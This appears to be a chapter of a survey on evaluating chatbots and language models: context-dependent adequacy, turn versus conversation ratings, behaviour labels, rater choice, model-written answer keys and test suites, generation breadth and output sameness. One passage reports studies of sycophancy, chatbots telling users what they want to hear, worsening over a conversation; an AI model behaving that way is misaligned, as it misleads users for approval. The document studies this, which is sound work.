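A rater can check a summary or a paraphrase against its source, but a chatbot's reply often has no source text, and the facts that determine whether it is adequate may not appear in the conversation. This makes premise 6 of the oracle's definition, that the input and the output contain all the context that matters, harder to accept for dialogue than for summaries.

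### One reply, several verdicts

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I've had a headache for three days", and it replies, "You should see a doctor." This is good advice for a person who fell off a ladder last week, but it is useless to someone who mentioned two messages earlier that a doctor had examined them that morning, or to a novelist who wants the next line of a scene. A person who can't afford a doctor needs to know how long the headache can safely wait.

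All four could send the same message and get the same reply, so that pair doesn't determine the verdict. A defender of the oracle can answer that the latest message is only part of the input. Let

i = (m, h, u, g)

where m is the message, h the earlier conversation, u the facts about the user and g what the user wants. Φ(i, o) can then be 1 for the person who fell and 0 for the novelist, and the definition stands.

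This repair makes nearly every input unique, because hardly any two users share the same h, u and g. Evaluators can't collect several references for an input that occurs once. They can't easily run two chatbots on the same inputs either, because after the first exchange h includes the chatbot's own replies, which affect what the user says next. An outside rater can read m and h but has to guess u and g.

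Raters may guess differently about what a user needs. In a case from *GrowLoop* (2026), a user is about to be late on the third day of a job because of subway maintenance. One annotator thought the user only needed to hear that the disruption was a good enough excuse, while another praised the chatbot's advice as logical and thorough. Rereading the conversation wouldn't show which annotator had understood the user.

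Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the judged safety of advice depends on facts about the user. They put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate the safety of the advice from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, the judge rated the advice about 5 ("safe"). When it received the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with heavy debts and a chronic illness, it rated the same advice about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few problems, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

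People might supply the missing facts themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to the question, the score for the chatbots' advice to highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but a judge without the full profile still rated the advice about a point too high. Nobody compared the judge's scores with those of experts, so the direction of these differences is more credible than their size. More context doesn't always help an automatic judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), explanations of the user's request made safety verdicts more accurate on one dataset and had no significant effect on another.

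### Good turns and good conversations

Even with complete context, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge each of the chatbot's replies (a *turn*) or the conversation as a whole. If each turn is adequate with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance that a conversation of n turns contains no failure is

pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and n = 20, this probability is 0.36, so almost two thirds of conversations contain at least one inadequate reply. For 90% of conversations to contain none, p would have to be about 0.995.

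If failures aren't independent across turns, a 95% adequacy rate per turn isn't enough to work out how many conversations contain a failure. The failures might all be in the same 5% of conversations, or every conversation might contain exactly one.

Failure rates can also change as a conversation goes on. *FIGS* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in conversations with five replies. Only 6% of the failures occurred in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if they were spread evenly, and 57% to 63% occurred in the last two. These figures may overstate the trend, because the judge cited only the clearest example in each conversation and failures grew more serious over time. Cold or lecturing replies were more common early on, with 34% to 38% of them in the first reply. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play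 Dialogues* (2025), the rated quality of a model's replies fell by about 0.03 points per turn relative to human replies. A test that stops after one exchange would miss most of these problems.

Some failures appear only across several turns. *SKG-Eval* (2026) requires an evaluator to detect cases where the latest reply seems acceptable in isolation but the sequence of replies is not. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) includes a conversation in which a chatbot tells a churchgoer that it hasn't been to church in a long time, then says in its next reply that it has probably never been to a service. Each remark would be acceptable alone, but the two conflict.

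Repetition has the same effect. CEM, another chatbot in their pilot study, was designed for empathy and had leading reported results on single replies. In one conversation it wished the user luck, said it was sure the user would be fine, said it was happy for the user and, when asked what it did for work, said it was sure the user would do great. Students rated its conversations 1.1 out of 5 on average, though there were only 12 conversations.

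A conversation can also succeed despite a bad turn. If a chatbot misunderstands a question but answers correctly after the user rephrases it, the user may leave satisfied. The verdict on a conversation is therefore not simply the product of the verdicts on its turns.

Recent comparisons of single replies with whole conversations have had different results. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) interrupted 21 exemplary sales conversations at a total of 50 points and compared an AI's next reply with the human one. The AI's reply was judged better 19 times, worse 19 times and equal 12 times, but over whole conversations the AI failed on strategy because of when and how often it acted. Fifty comparisons are too few to establish that the single replies were equally good, but no single comparison could have shown the faults in timing.

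In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated 695 of their own conversations, judging the empathy of each reply and of the conversation as a whole. A single poor reply was associated with a substantially lower overall rating. Averaging over turns would mostly hide this effect, since one poor reply in 20 lowers the share of adequate turns only from 100% to 95%.

By contrast, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that average turn scores closely tracked scores for full conversations. The automatic judge scored each reply with only the user's preceding message as context, so most of the risk in those conversations must have been recognisable without the history. That is plausible for dangerous advice but less so for contradictions, which a judge can't detect without the earlier turns.

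### Replies that fit almost anything

"I don't know" is a sensible answer to most questions, and "That's nice" a sensible response to most statements. Such replies belong to the acceptable sets of a great many inputs, so a chatbot that says nothing else can still have a high adequacy rate.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) evaluated Meena, then a new chatbot from Google. The researchers also built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged its replies sensible more often than those of DialoGPT, a real language model. The researchers therefore added a second yes/no question, which asked whether each sensible reply was specific to the context. In reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" isn't specific, but "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is. They averaged the percentages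 of sensible and specific replies to get a score called SSA.

| System | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

These figures come from 1,477 fixed conversation openings. In free conversations, the full version of Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Since 97% of the people's replies were sensible, only about 75% can have been specific, so people often give bland replies too. Raters agreed less often about specificity (66% of the time, Krippendorff's alpha 0.30) than about sensibleness (76%, alpha 0.42).

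Adding the second question ranks the two systems correctly, but the average still gives GenericBot half a mark for every sensible reply. If an adequate reply had to be both sensible and specific, GenericBot would score 0% and DialoGPT 39%. That stricter rule would fail "I don't know" even when it is the honest answer. It would also pass the remark about Federer, although a chatbot's claim to watch tennis is false.

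### Labels for particular behaviours

Finch, Finch and Choi replaced the question about quality with questions about behaviour. In their method, ABC-Eval, annotators give each of the chatbot's replies 16 yes/no labels. Among other things, they record whether the reply contradicts common sense, ignores what the user just said, shows empathy or switches the topic. Annotators need the earlier conversation for three of the labels, which mark whether the reply contradicts the chatbot itself, contradicts the user, or repeats information inappropriately. A chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

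They collected 400 conversations between 46 students and four chatbots, with about 30 messages each, half of them from the chatbot. Paid annotators then labelled the replies. Before starting on a group of labels, each annotator practised on three specially written conversations, with explanations of any mistakes, and had to do well on the third. Annotators also rated turns and whole conversations from 1 to 5, and compared conversations in pairs.

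In early pilots, agreement between annotators depended heavily on the task format. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 when annotators had to apply four to nine labels at once, and 0.49 when each task had one to four related labels. Part of the improvement came from better-educated annotators, but alpha also rose from 0.39 to 0.50 among those with graduate-level education. Each pilot used at most six conversations. In the main study, two annotators independently labelled 100 conversations and agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most ratings or comparisons.

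The labels also distinguished the chatbots better. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the self-contradiction label showed significant differences between five of the six pairs of chatbots, while the overall rating of the conversation showed one. The test seems to treat replies as independent, which would exaggerate significance if contradictions cluster in certain conversations. A chatbot that contradicts itself less is also not necessarily better, though Finch and colleagues found that the behaviour labels as a group predicted the students' own quality ratings better than the other methods did.

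About 15% to 20% of the replies contradicted common sense. At 15%, a conversation with 15 independent replies would have only a 9% chance of containing no such error. The chatbots are now very old, but developers can see from the breakdown what to fix, which they can't from an adequacy rate. The breakdown does take longer to produce. Labelling with the final, reduced set took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 for rating each turn on eight qualities and 2.8 for rating the conversation once on the same qualities.

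Labels of this kind narrow the verdict, so it depends less on who the user is. An annotator can see that two remarks about church contradict each other without knowing anything about the churchgoer. But someone still has to decide how much each behaviour matters, and a conversation with none of the listed faults may still be pointless. *MEDAL* (2025) asks annotators whether particular problems occur and then for an overall score from 1 to 5. Its annotators agreed on over 89% of the yes/no labels on average, though for rare problems much of that agreement could be chance.

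### Who should judge

Like the Spot The Bot data, most of the evaluations above relied on outsiders who read conversations they had taken no part in. Unlike these outsiders, the user knows u and g, so the user's verdict seems better.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared the students' ratings of their own ABC-Eval conversations with those of three groups of outsiders. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality on the scale from 1 to 5:

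| Outside group | Agreement with the user | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Other students | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot developers | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Crowdworkers agreed with the users almost as well as with each other, so the main reason for the low figure can't be that they hadn't taken part in the conversation. The other two groups, eight outside students and three developers, each agreed much better among themselves than with the users. This could mean that outsiders share impressions that users don't, but both groups were small. It mattered less who gave the ratings when the aim was to compare chatbots, since all the groups except the developers found differences of similar size between them.

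*Substance over Style* (2025) compared the ratings that 31 users of coaching chatbots gave to 155 conversations with those of experts and an automatic judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with users ranged from 0.25 to 0.52, depending on the questionnaire, and the automatic judge's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41. The experts had an advantage because the comparison used the average of three experts' ratings.

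Averaging makes outside ratings more stable, but not necessarily closer to the user's. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had crowdworkers read 200 conversations about films and answer 18 questions from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised these to 0.69 and 0.41. Many of the questions also received nearly the same answers, as if raters had formed one general impression and applied it throughout. The study had no ratings from the original participants, so it can't show whether outsiders who agreed with each other also agreed with the user.

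An automatic judge can predict a user's satisfaction better when it is given that user's past ratings. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, collected 6,474 turns that 90 users had rated for their own satisfaction during tasks such as planning trips and meals. Judges without information about the user had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with these ratings. A judge with a summary of the user's earlier ratings and requirements reached 0.36. But reusing the user's score from the most similar earlier turn gave 0.33, so much of the gain may come from information about how generously each person scores. The summary was more useful for finding the turns that had left users dissatisfied.

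Users can also misjudge a response by overlooking a contradiction or believing a false claim. Sycophancy works because people enjoy it, and someone with a dangerous headache may prefer a chatbot that says it is nothing serious. Evaluators can't measure a user's reliability in the usual way, by comparing their judgements with a second person's, because no one else has the same knowledge of what the user wanted.

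The better judge therefore depends on what is being judged. Only the user can say whether "You should see a doctor" answered the question they meant to ask, but a physician can better judge whether the headache needed attention. If the user calls the reply useless and the physician calls it essential, an oracle that returns a single bit can record only one of those judgements.

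## The acceptable set as a whole: listing it and covering it

An oracle judges one output at a time, such as whether (b) is an adequate summary of the council news. But writing an answer key requires listing the adequate outputs, and checking whether a system's suggestions are varied requires looking at many of them together.

### Answer keys as samples

A reference is one member of the acceptable set, and an answer key usually contains a few more. Suppose everything on the key is correct, and the evaluator accepts only outputs that appear on it. The key is then a binary metric with a specificity of 1. Its sensitivity, ρ, is the share of the system's adequate outputs that happen to be on the key, so

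observed acceptance rate = α · ρ

If a system has an α of 0.9 and the key lists 40% of its adequate summaries, the system will score 36%. Another system with the same α might score 27% because its phrasing is less like that of the key's author.

People can't write complete keys for open-ended tasks. Dreyer and Marcu found that even a list of billions of translations omits some good ones. Bojar and colleagues' translators overlapped little, which suggests that a key written by one would exclude most of the other's work. Giving partial credit for similarity raises the scores of good outputs that aren't on the key, but it also raises the scores of false ones like (d).

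A complete answer key seems more feasible when the answers are short, as when a question asks for a word meaning "begin". Language models now write many such keys, as well as the tests used to decide whether a program is correct.

### Recognising answers and listing them

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well language models judge answers with how well they list them. In the simplest test, a model received 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit the rule. A computer could work out the acceptable set exactly, so the test needed no rater.

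The score for both jobs was F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted words that are right) with recall (the share of right words that the model accepted):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If five words fit the rule and a model lists three of them plus one wrong word, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67.

| Model | Judging one word at a time | Listing the words |
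|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The models were given all the words, so they didn't need to generate candidates. They could also interpret the rules correctly. When Chen and colleagues asked three of the Qwen models to write each rule as a short program and ran the programs on the words, the F1 was at least 0.98. Part of the smallest model's difficulty was copying, since 42% of the items it listed in a follow-up test weren't among the 15 words.

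Reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, nearly closed the gap, presumably because the model could check each word for a double letter. That check follows a simple rule, and nobody has a comparable rule for identifying good summaries of the council news.

Chen and colleagues tested only language models. People could go through a list of 15 words with a pencil, and would probably do well at both tasks.

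### Tests that reject correct programs

Programmers check a program with a *test suite*, a set of inputs and the output expected for each. A suite serves as an answer key when there are too many correct programs to list. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for 164 programming problems, given only a description of each problem, and then ran the suites on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs.

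Test suites written by the four Qwen2.5 models accepted 19% to 42% of the correct programs, although the same models judged individual programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. These suites rejected at least 94% of the incorrect programs, so a developer who tried them only on faulty code would have overrated them. Suites that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without reasoning accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs, respectively.

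Most of the bad suites contained wrong expected results. In a closer look at 164 suites by one model, 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution for this reason. Similarly, a suite for the leap year function that expected "true" for 1900 would fail every correct program. Reasoning helped less reliably here than with the word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Opus 4.8's suites accepted from 49% to 79%, but GPT-5.1's suites didn't improve.

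Discarding every suite that rejects a program already known to be correct removes most of the harm. When Chen and colleagues did this, the remaining Qwen suites wrongly rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, but only 20% to 39% of the suites were left. They recovered many of the discarded suites by running the known program and replacing the wrong expected results with its output, which raised one model's share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. An evaluator of summaries can run a similar check by trying a new metric on a few summaries that people have already accepted.

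Even the surviving suites wrongly rejected correct programs from some models more often than from others. The correct programs in these tests came from Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues used correct programs from other models, one model's repaired suites wrongly rejected about 8% of them, up from 4%. They attribute the rise to differences in style between Qwen models and the rest. But the rise was even larger for repaired suites written by Llama and Mistral models, so the second batch of programs may simply have been more unusual.

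### Why missing answers are hard to find

A reviewer can check each entry in an answer key by judging whether it is acceptable. To notice that an acceptable answer is missing, the reviewer has to think of that answer first.

Even with a perfect oracle, a reviewer who doesn't know how many acceptable answers there should be can establish that the key is complete only by checking every possible output. Two possible acceptable sets might differ in a single answer that isn't on the key and that the reviewer never asks about. The oracle's replies would be identical for both sets, but the key could be complete for one and incomplete for the other. Chen and colleagues point out that this limit applies to people as much as to models.

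Chen and colleagues also measured it for models. They took lists of synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database, either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, and asked a model to correct each list. Two mid-sized Qwen models removed 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest Qwen model restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unlisted words to lists they hadn't altered. Some of those additions may have been good, since WordNet leaves out real synonyms.

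The lists of 15 words avoid that doubt. On those lists, GPT-5.1 restored missing words 64% of the time, but it also added words to 54% of the keys that needed none, and the difference could be due to chance. For wrong entries, the corresponding figures were 94% and 64%, which is a clear difference.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their school testing service, where models wrote the answer keys for fill-in-the-blank questions. An automatic grader attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. This is weak evidence, because the grader confirmed only a quarter of its failing verdicts on such questions when it graded them again.

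### Training on an incomplete key

A developer can train a model by rewarding it whenever its output matches an answer key. The model then gets no reward for a good answer missing from the key, but it does get one for a bad answer the key includes.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a number that meets a condition, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. They rewarded one version using a larger model's answer keys, which contained 93% of the right numbers and very few wrong ones, and the other using the exact sets of right numbers. On new conditions, the first version was right 95.3% of the time and the second 97.2%. The exact sets gave better results in all six pairs of training runs, though the difference in one pair was only 0.1 points.

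For synonyms, the model-written keys contained only 51% of WordNet's words, and the loss was 18.5 points. That loss figure is less trustworthy because WordNet supplied the rewards for the better version and was also the standard for scoring both versions, so a valid synonym missing from WordNet counted as a mistake. The keys also contained wrong words, since about a quarter of the answers they rewarded at the start of training weren't in WordNet's lists.

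The developer in such a case would see nothing wrong, because the model's score against its own key keeps rising.

### One safe answer

A perfect oracle would remove the need for a key, but the adequacy rate would still leave out something important. Let q(o | i) be the probability that a system returns the output o for the input i. The adequacy rate for that input is

α(i) = Σ q(o | i), summed over all o in R₊(i)

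The sum depends only on how much probability falls inside the acceptable set, so it is the same whether the system spreads its answers over a thousand acceptable outputs or always gives the same one.

Suppose the council holds a competition to name the park that will replace the Elm Street pool, and 500 residents ask the same chatbot for a suggestion. It tells all of them "Elm Street Gardens". The name is acceptable, so α is 100%, but the council receives the same idea 500 times. The chatbot lacks *breadth*, the extent to which its outputs cover the acceptable set.

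### Validity and coverage together

Hanneke and colleagues require a system to be both valid and broad. Their learner can draw random examples of real texts, all of them valid, and can query an "invalidity oracle" about any text. The oracle returns 1 if the text is bad.

They measure coverage by how likely the system would be to produce the real texts:

loss = average over real texts x of min(M, log(1/q(x)))

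Here q(x) is the probability that the system produces x, and M is the cap on the loss for each text. A text that the system would never produce has a loss of M, so a system that only ever gives one safe answer has a loss of M on nearly everything people write. The aim is to minimize the loss while almost never producing an invalid text.

The number of questions the learner must ask the oracle depends on whether the final system must belong to a family fixed in advance. For example, suppose every system in the family produces the same safe sentence half the time and a different second sentence the rest of the time. Only one of these second sentences is valid, and the learner can't tell which from the real texts. It has to ask about them one by one, which takes about 500,000 questions on average if there are a million candidates.

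Hanneke and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with a less artificial family. Each output has d features that can be on or off, and a system in the family keeps some of them off and sets the rest at random. The real texts have only one feature on at a time, so we can't tell from them which features go together. Each question to the oracle rules out at most one of a huge number of combinations, so the number of questions needed grows exponentially with d.

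The escape is to let the final system lie outside the family. In the simple example, all the real texts are the safe sentence, so a system that always produces it is valid and covers everything. The general method works in rounds:

1. Choose the system in the family that best fits the real texts while avoiding every output that the oracle has rejected so far.
2. Draw outputs from this system and ask the oracle about them. If it rejects none, stop.
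3. Otherwise, add the rejected outputs to the list and start the next round.
4. If no system has passed after R rounds, pick one of the R systems at random. Let it produce only texts that at least one later system could also produce, and replace anything else with a text known to be valid.

The last step works because the later systems avoid everything the oracle has rejected. If an earlier system often produced invalid texts that a later one could also produce, the oracle would probably have caught one of them and ruled the later system out. The filter also reduces coverage only slightly, because a real text is lost only if the chosen system is the last one that could produce it, and the chance of that is at most 1 in R. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the size of the family, so squaring the number of systems only doubles the number of questions.

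This measure of coverage depends on what people already write, so a brilliant name for the park that no resident would have thought of does not reduce the loss.

### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what is possible without an oracle. In their game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, so an infinite acceptable set counts as one. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string from the language that the opponent hasn't revealed yet. It gets no feedback on whether it was right. It succeeds if it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

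Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers, and the language is either all of them or, for some n, the numbers up to n plus every multiple of 10. If the opponent has revealed the numbers from 1 to 57, the language could be the full set or the one with n = 57. The same ambiguity remains however many numbers the opponent reveals, so the generator can't count on ever identifying the language. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that many lists of languages have this problem.

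It can still avoid mistakes by naming only multiples of 10, which belong to every language on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every list of infinite languages has a successful strategy, as long as the list can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A generator can succeed in this sense with very little variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that it may never produce some strings in the language. If the language is all the whole numbers, a generator that produces only multiples of 10 misses at least nine tenths of it. To avoid invalid strings, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own method generates from smaller and smaller languages, and may end up in a vanishingly small part of the true one. They compare this to *mode collapse*, where a model produces only a few kinds of output. A generator that guesses too broadly produces invalid strings, which they compare to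 hallucination. They left open whether a generator must give up breadth to avoid invalid strings, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and other papers then took up.

In the number game, a bolder strategy does much better. Whenever the opponent reveals a new number that isn't a multiple of 10, the generator names the smallest number that nobody has named yet. Otherwise it names the smallest unnamed multiple of 10. If the language stops at some n, the opponent can reveal only finitely many non-multiples of 10, so the generator takes only finitely many risks and eventually stops making mistakes. If the language is all the whole numbers, the opponent has to keep revealing non-multiples of 10, and the generator names about half of all the whole numbers.

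Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that a generator can always do this well. They put the strings of the language in a fixed order and measure breadth by the *lower density*:

lim inf (N → ∞) of (how many of the first N strings the generator ever produces) / N

The "lim inf" is the lowest level that the share keeps returning to as N grows. They constructed a generator whose output has a lower density of at least 1/2 for every list, while their earlier method guaranteed only 1/8. If the opponent reveals only a part of the language with lower density δ, the guarantee becomes δ/2.

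No generator can guarantee coverage above 1/2. Even if it knows the language, the opponent can name about half of the strings first, and only strings the opponent hasn't named count. The limit comes from this rule, so it doesn't mean that a chatbot can cover at most half of the good answers to a question.

Kleinberg and Wei cite a proof that, for some lists, no algorithm can produce all the remaining strings if the examples stop at some point. In the number game, for example, if the opponent stops at 57, a generator that then names every larger number may be wrong about most of them, and one that names only multiples of 10 may miss most of the language.

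### Gaps in particular regions

A set can have a high density and still have large gaps. Suppose we delete the whole numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for every k, such as the eleven from 1,024 to 1,034. The gaps get longer without limit, but they are so far apart that the remaining numbers still have density 1. Similarly, a text generator could cover nearly everything that people write about a town and produce almost nothing about its swimming pools.

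*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) looks at every long stretch of the language and measures breadth by the lowest share that the generator produces. By this stricter standard, there are lists of languages for which every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave out almost all of some arbitrarily long stretches.

The reason is easiest to see in a formula from a later paper. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, consider a chain of possible languages, each contained in the one before. The chain divides the true language into layers. In the number game, far enough along, there is a layer of multiples of 10 and a layer of all the other numbers. If Dᵢ is the i-th layer and J is a stretch of |J| strings, the share of J that the generator can secure is

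(1/|J|) · Σ ⌊|Dᵢ ∩ J| / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The opponent can take the first string in each layer, and the generator can then answer with another from the same layer. If all 12 strings in a stretch belong to one layer, the generator gets 6 of them. If they fall into four layers of three, it gets 4. If each string has a layer to itself, it gets none.

Kleinberg and Wei derive the exact best guarantee from this score and show that the guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list. When the strings lie along a line, as numbers do, one generator can achieve the best guarantee for every language on the list. Language models represent texts as points in a space with many dimensions, where a generator may have to do worse on one language to do better on another.

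These results concern the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the order of the examples. They assume unlimited time and computing power, and they allow any finite number of early mistakes. We can't use them to predict how varied a particular chatbot will be, but they show that avoiding errors doesn't by itself restrict a generator to a tiny part of the acceptable set, although it can force the generator to miss some acceptable outputs.

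### When one correct answer is enough

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* takes the opposite view of what a system is for. It judges a system by how often its answers are correct, and doesn't require it to give each answer as often as the people who supplied the examples did. The paper argues that most questions to a chatbot are like mathematics olympiad problems, where a contestant needs one correct proof and the many other ways to write it up don't matter.

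Copying those people's habits may not even be possible. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a system can get full marks without training, but no finite set of examples would show which answers a particular person prefers on questions outside the set.

The paper also shows that imitation can fail at the simpler goal. Suppose all the example summaries are short, and the learner is considering two oracles, one that accepts only short summaries and one that also accepts word-for-word copies. The examples fit both, so a learner that picks any oracle consistent with them might choose the lenient one and return copies of new articles.

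The proposed method guards against this by keeping all the possible oracles in play. Each starts with a weight of 1. For every question, the learner gives the answer with the greatest total weight behind it, and then receives an example of a correct answer. It drops every oracle that rejects the example. It doubles the weight of every oracle that accepts the example but would have rejected the learner's own answer. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the example did. The true oracle is never dropped, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After m mistakes, its weight is 2ᵐ, which can't exceed the number of oracles at the start, so

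m ≤ log₂(number of possible oracles)

With a million possible oracles, the learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes, no matter how many acceptable answers each question has.

This rule favours the answer that the most oracles would accept, which is likely to be a safe one. Variety helps when the system may offer several answers and only one needs to be right. The best second answer is then one that satisfies oracles that would reject the first. With three answers per question, the limit on mistakes for a million oracles falls from 20 to 10.

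Which view is right depends on how the outputs are used. Somebody who needs a sign translated, a bug fixed or a news item summarised will use only one text, so a system that always produces the same good one serves them well. Breadth matters when people compare several outputs, or when the outputs of many separate requests end up in the same place. In the park competition, every resident gets a good answer, and only the council, which sees all the entries, can tell that they are too similar.

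The council doesn't need the chatbot to suggest each name as often as people would. That stricter requirement suits other tasks, such as simulating survey answers.

### How similar the answers of current models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many good answers. They had each of 25 models answer 100 of these requests, 50 times per request, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed the similarity of the two lists, which was close to 1 for near-identical texts and between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

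In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers by different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company returned the same nine words. A sampling method meant to increase variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

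Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. They measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after this comparison, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

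They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

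To summarise such a distribution, they use the *effective number* of ideas:

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of idea k. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. The result was 6.2 for all the answers, but only 1.9 for the 617 that committed to a single metaphor, and 85% of those chose a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case against the claim that the responses fall into two groups, and they found that time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. But their own figures still show strikingly little variety on that topic. An oracle could reasonably accept every response that compares time to a river, so the models' adequacy rate might be close to 100%.

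Any such measurement also requires judging which outputs count as different. Schaeffer and colleagues' software divided the answers on a topic into between 4 and 52 groups, depending on the method. A rater who counts ideas faces the same difficulty as one who judges paraphrases, since "time is a river" and "time is a stream" could be one idea or two.

Neither study asked people for metaphors, and if most people would also compare time to a river, the models are no more repetitive than their users. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so at least some of the sameness depends on the prompt.

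## Graded scores, comparisons and checklists as alternatives

Candidate (b), "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote", is an adequate summary of the council news. So is (f), "The council voted 6–3 to close the Elm Street pool", which is better written and also identifies the pool and who voted. An editor who had both would print (f). The oracle can't help with this choice because, by definition, it returns 1 for every adequate output.

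The problem grows as systems improve and more of their outputs are adequate. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models judge 15,406 replies to 4,000 chatbot requests, about four per request. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more replies tied for the best verdict on 77% to 78% of the requests, so the choice among them was random.

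### Graded scores

A rater using a scale from 1 to 5 can give (f) a 5 and (b) a 4. The scale also shows how far a bad output falls short, so developers can see a system improve before any of its outputs are adequate.

Evaluators usually average the scores, which assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) object that a rater may see a bigger difference between a 1 and a 2 than between a 2 and a 3. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified doing so.

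Even when the steps on a rating scale are equal, rounding can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a rater has an exact opinion of each text, somewhere between 0 and 5, and rounds it up to the next whole number. All of system A's texts are worth 4.0, so A averages 4. Half of system B's texts are worth 3.1 and half 4.1, so they get 4s and 5s and average 4.5. B ranks above A, although its texts are worth only 3.6 on average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the order reverses whenever rounding raises the worse system's average more than the better system's, by a margin larger than the true difference between them. Rounding up always adds less than a point, so it can't reverse a true difference of a point or more.

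Raters also use the scale differently. Suppose two raters give (f) a 4 and (b) a 3, while a third gives (f) a 1 and (b) a 5. Candidate (b) then has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.0, although most raters prefer (f). That result is reasonable if the third rater feels more strongly, but some people just use the ends of the scale more. When experts scored paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another.

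Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose showing every rater the same best and worst possible outputs, so that the ends of the scale mean the same thing to everyone. This may work for translation, but nobody can identify the best possible story. For tasks like story writing, they suggest showing raters some outputs from two systems and asking each rater how likely they are to prefer one system to the other.

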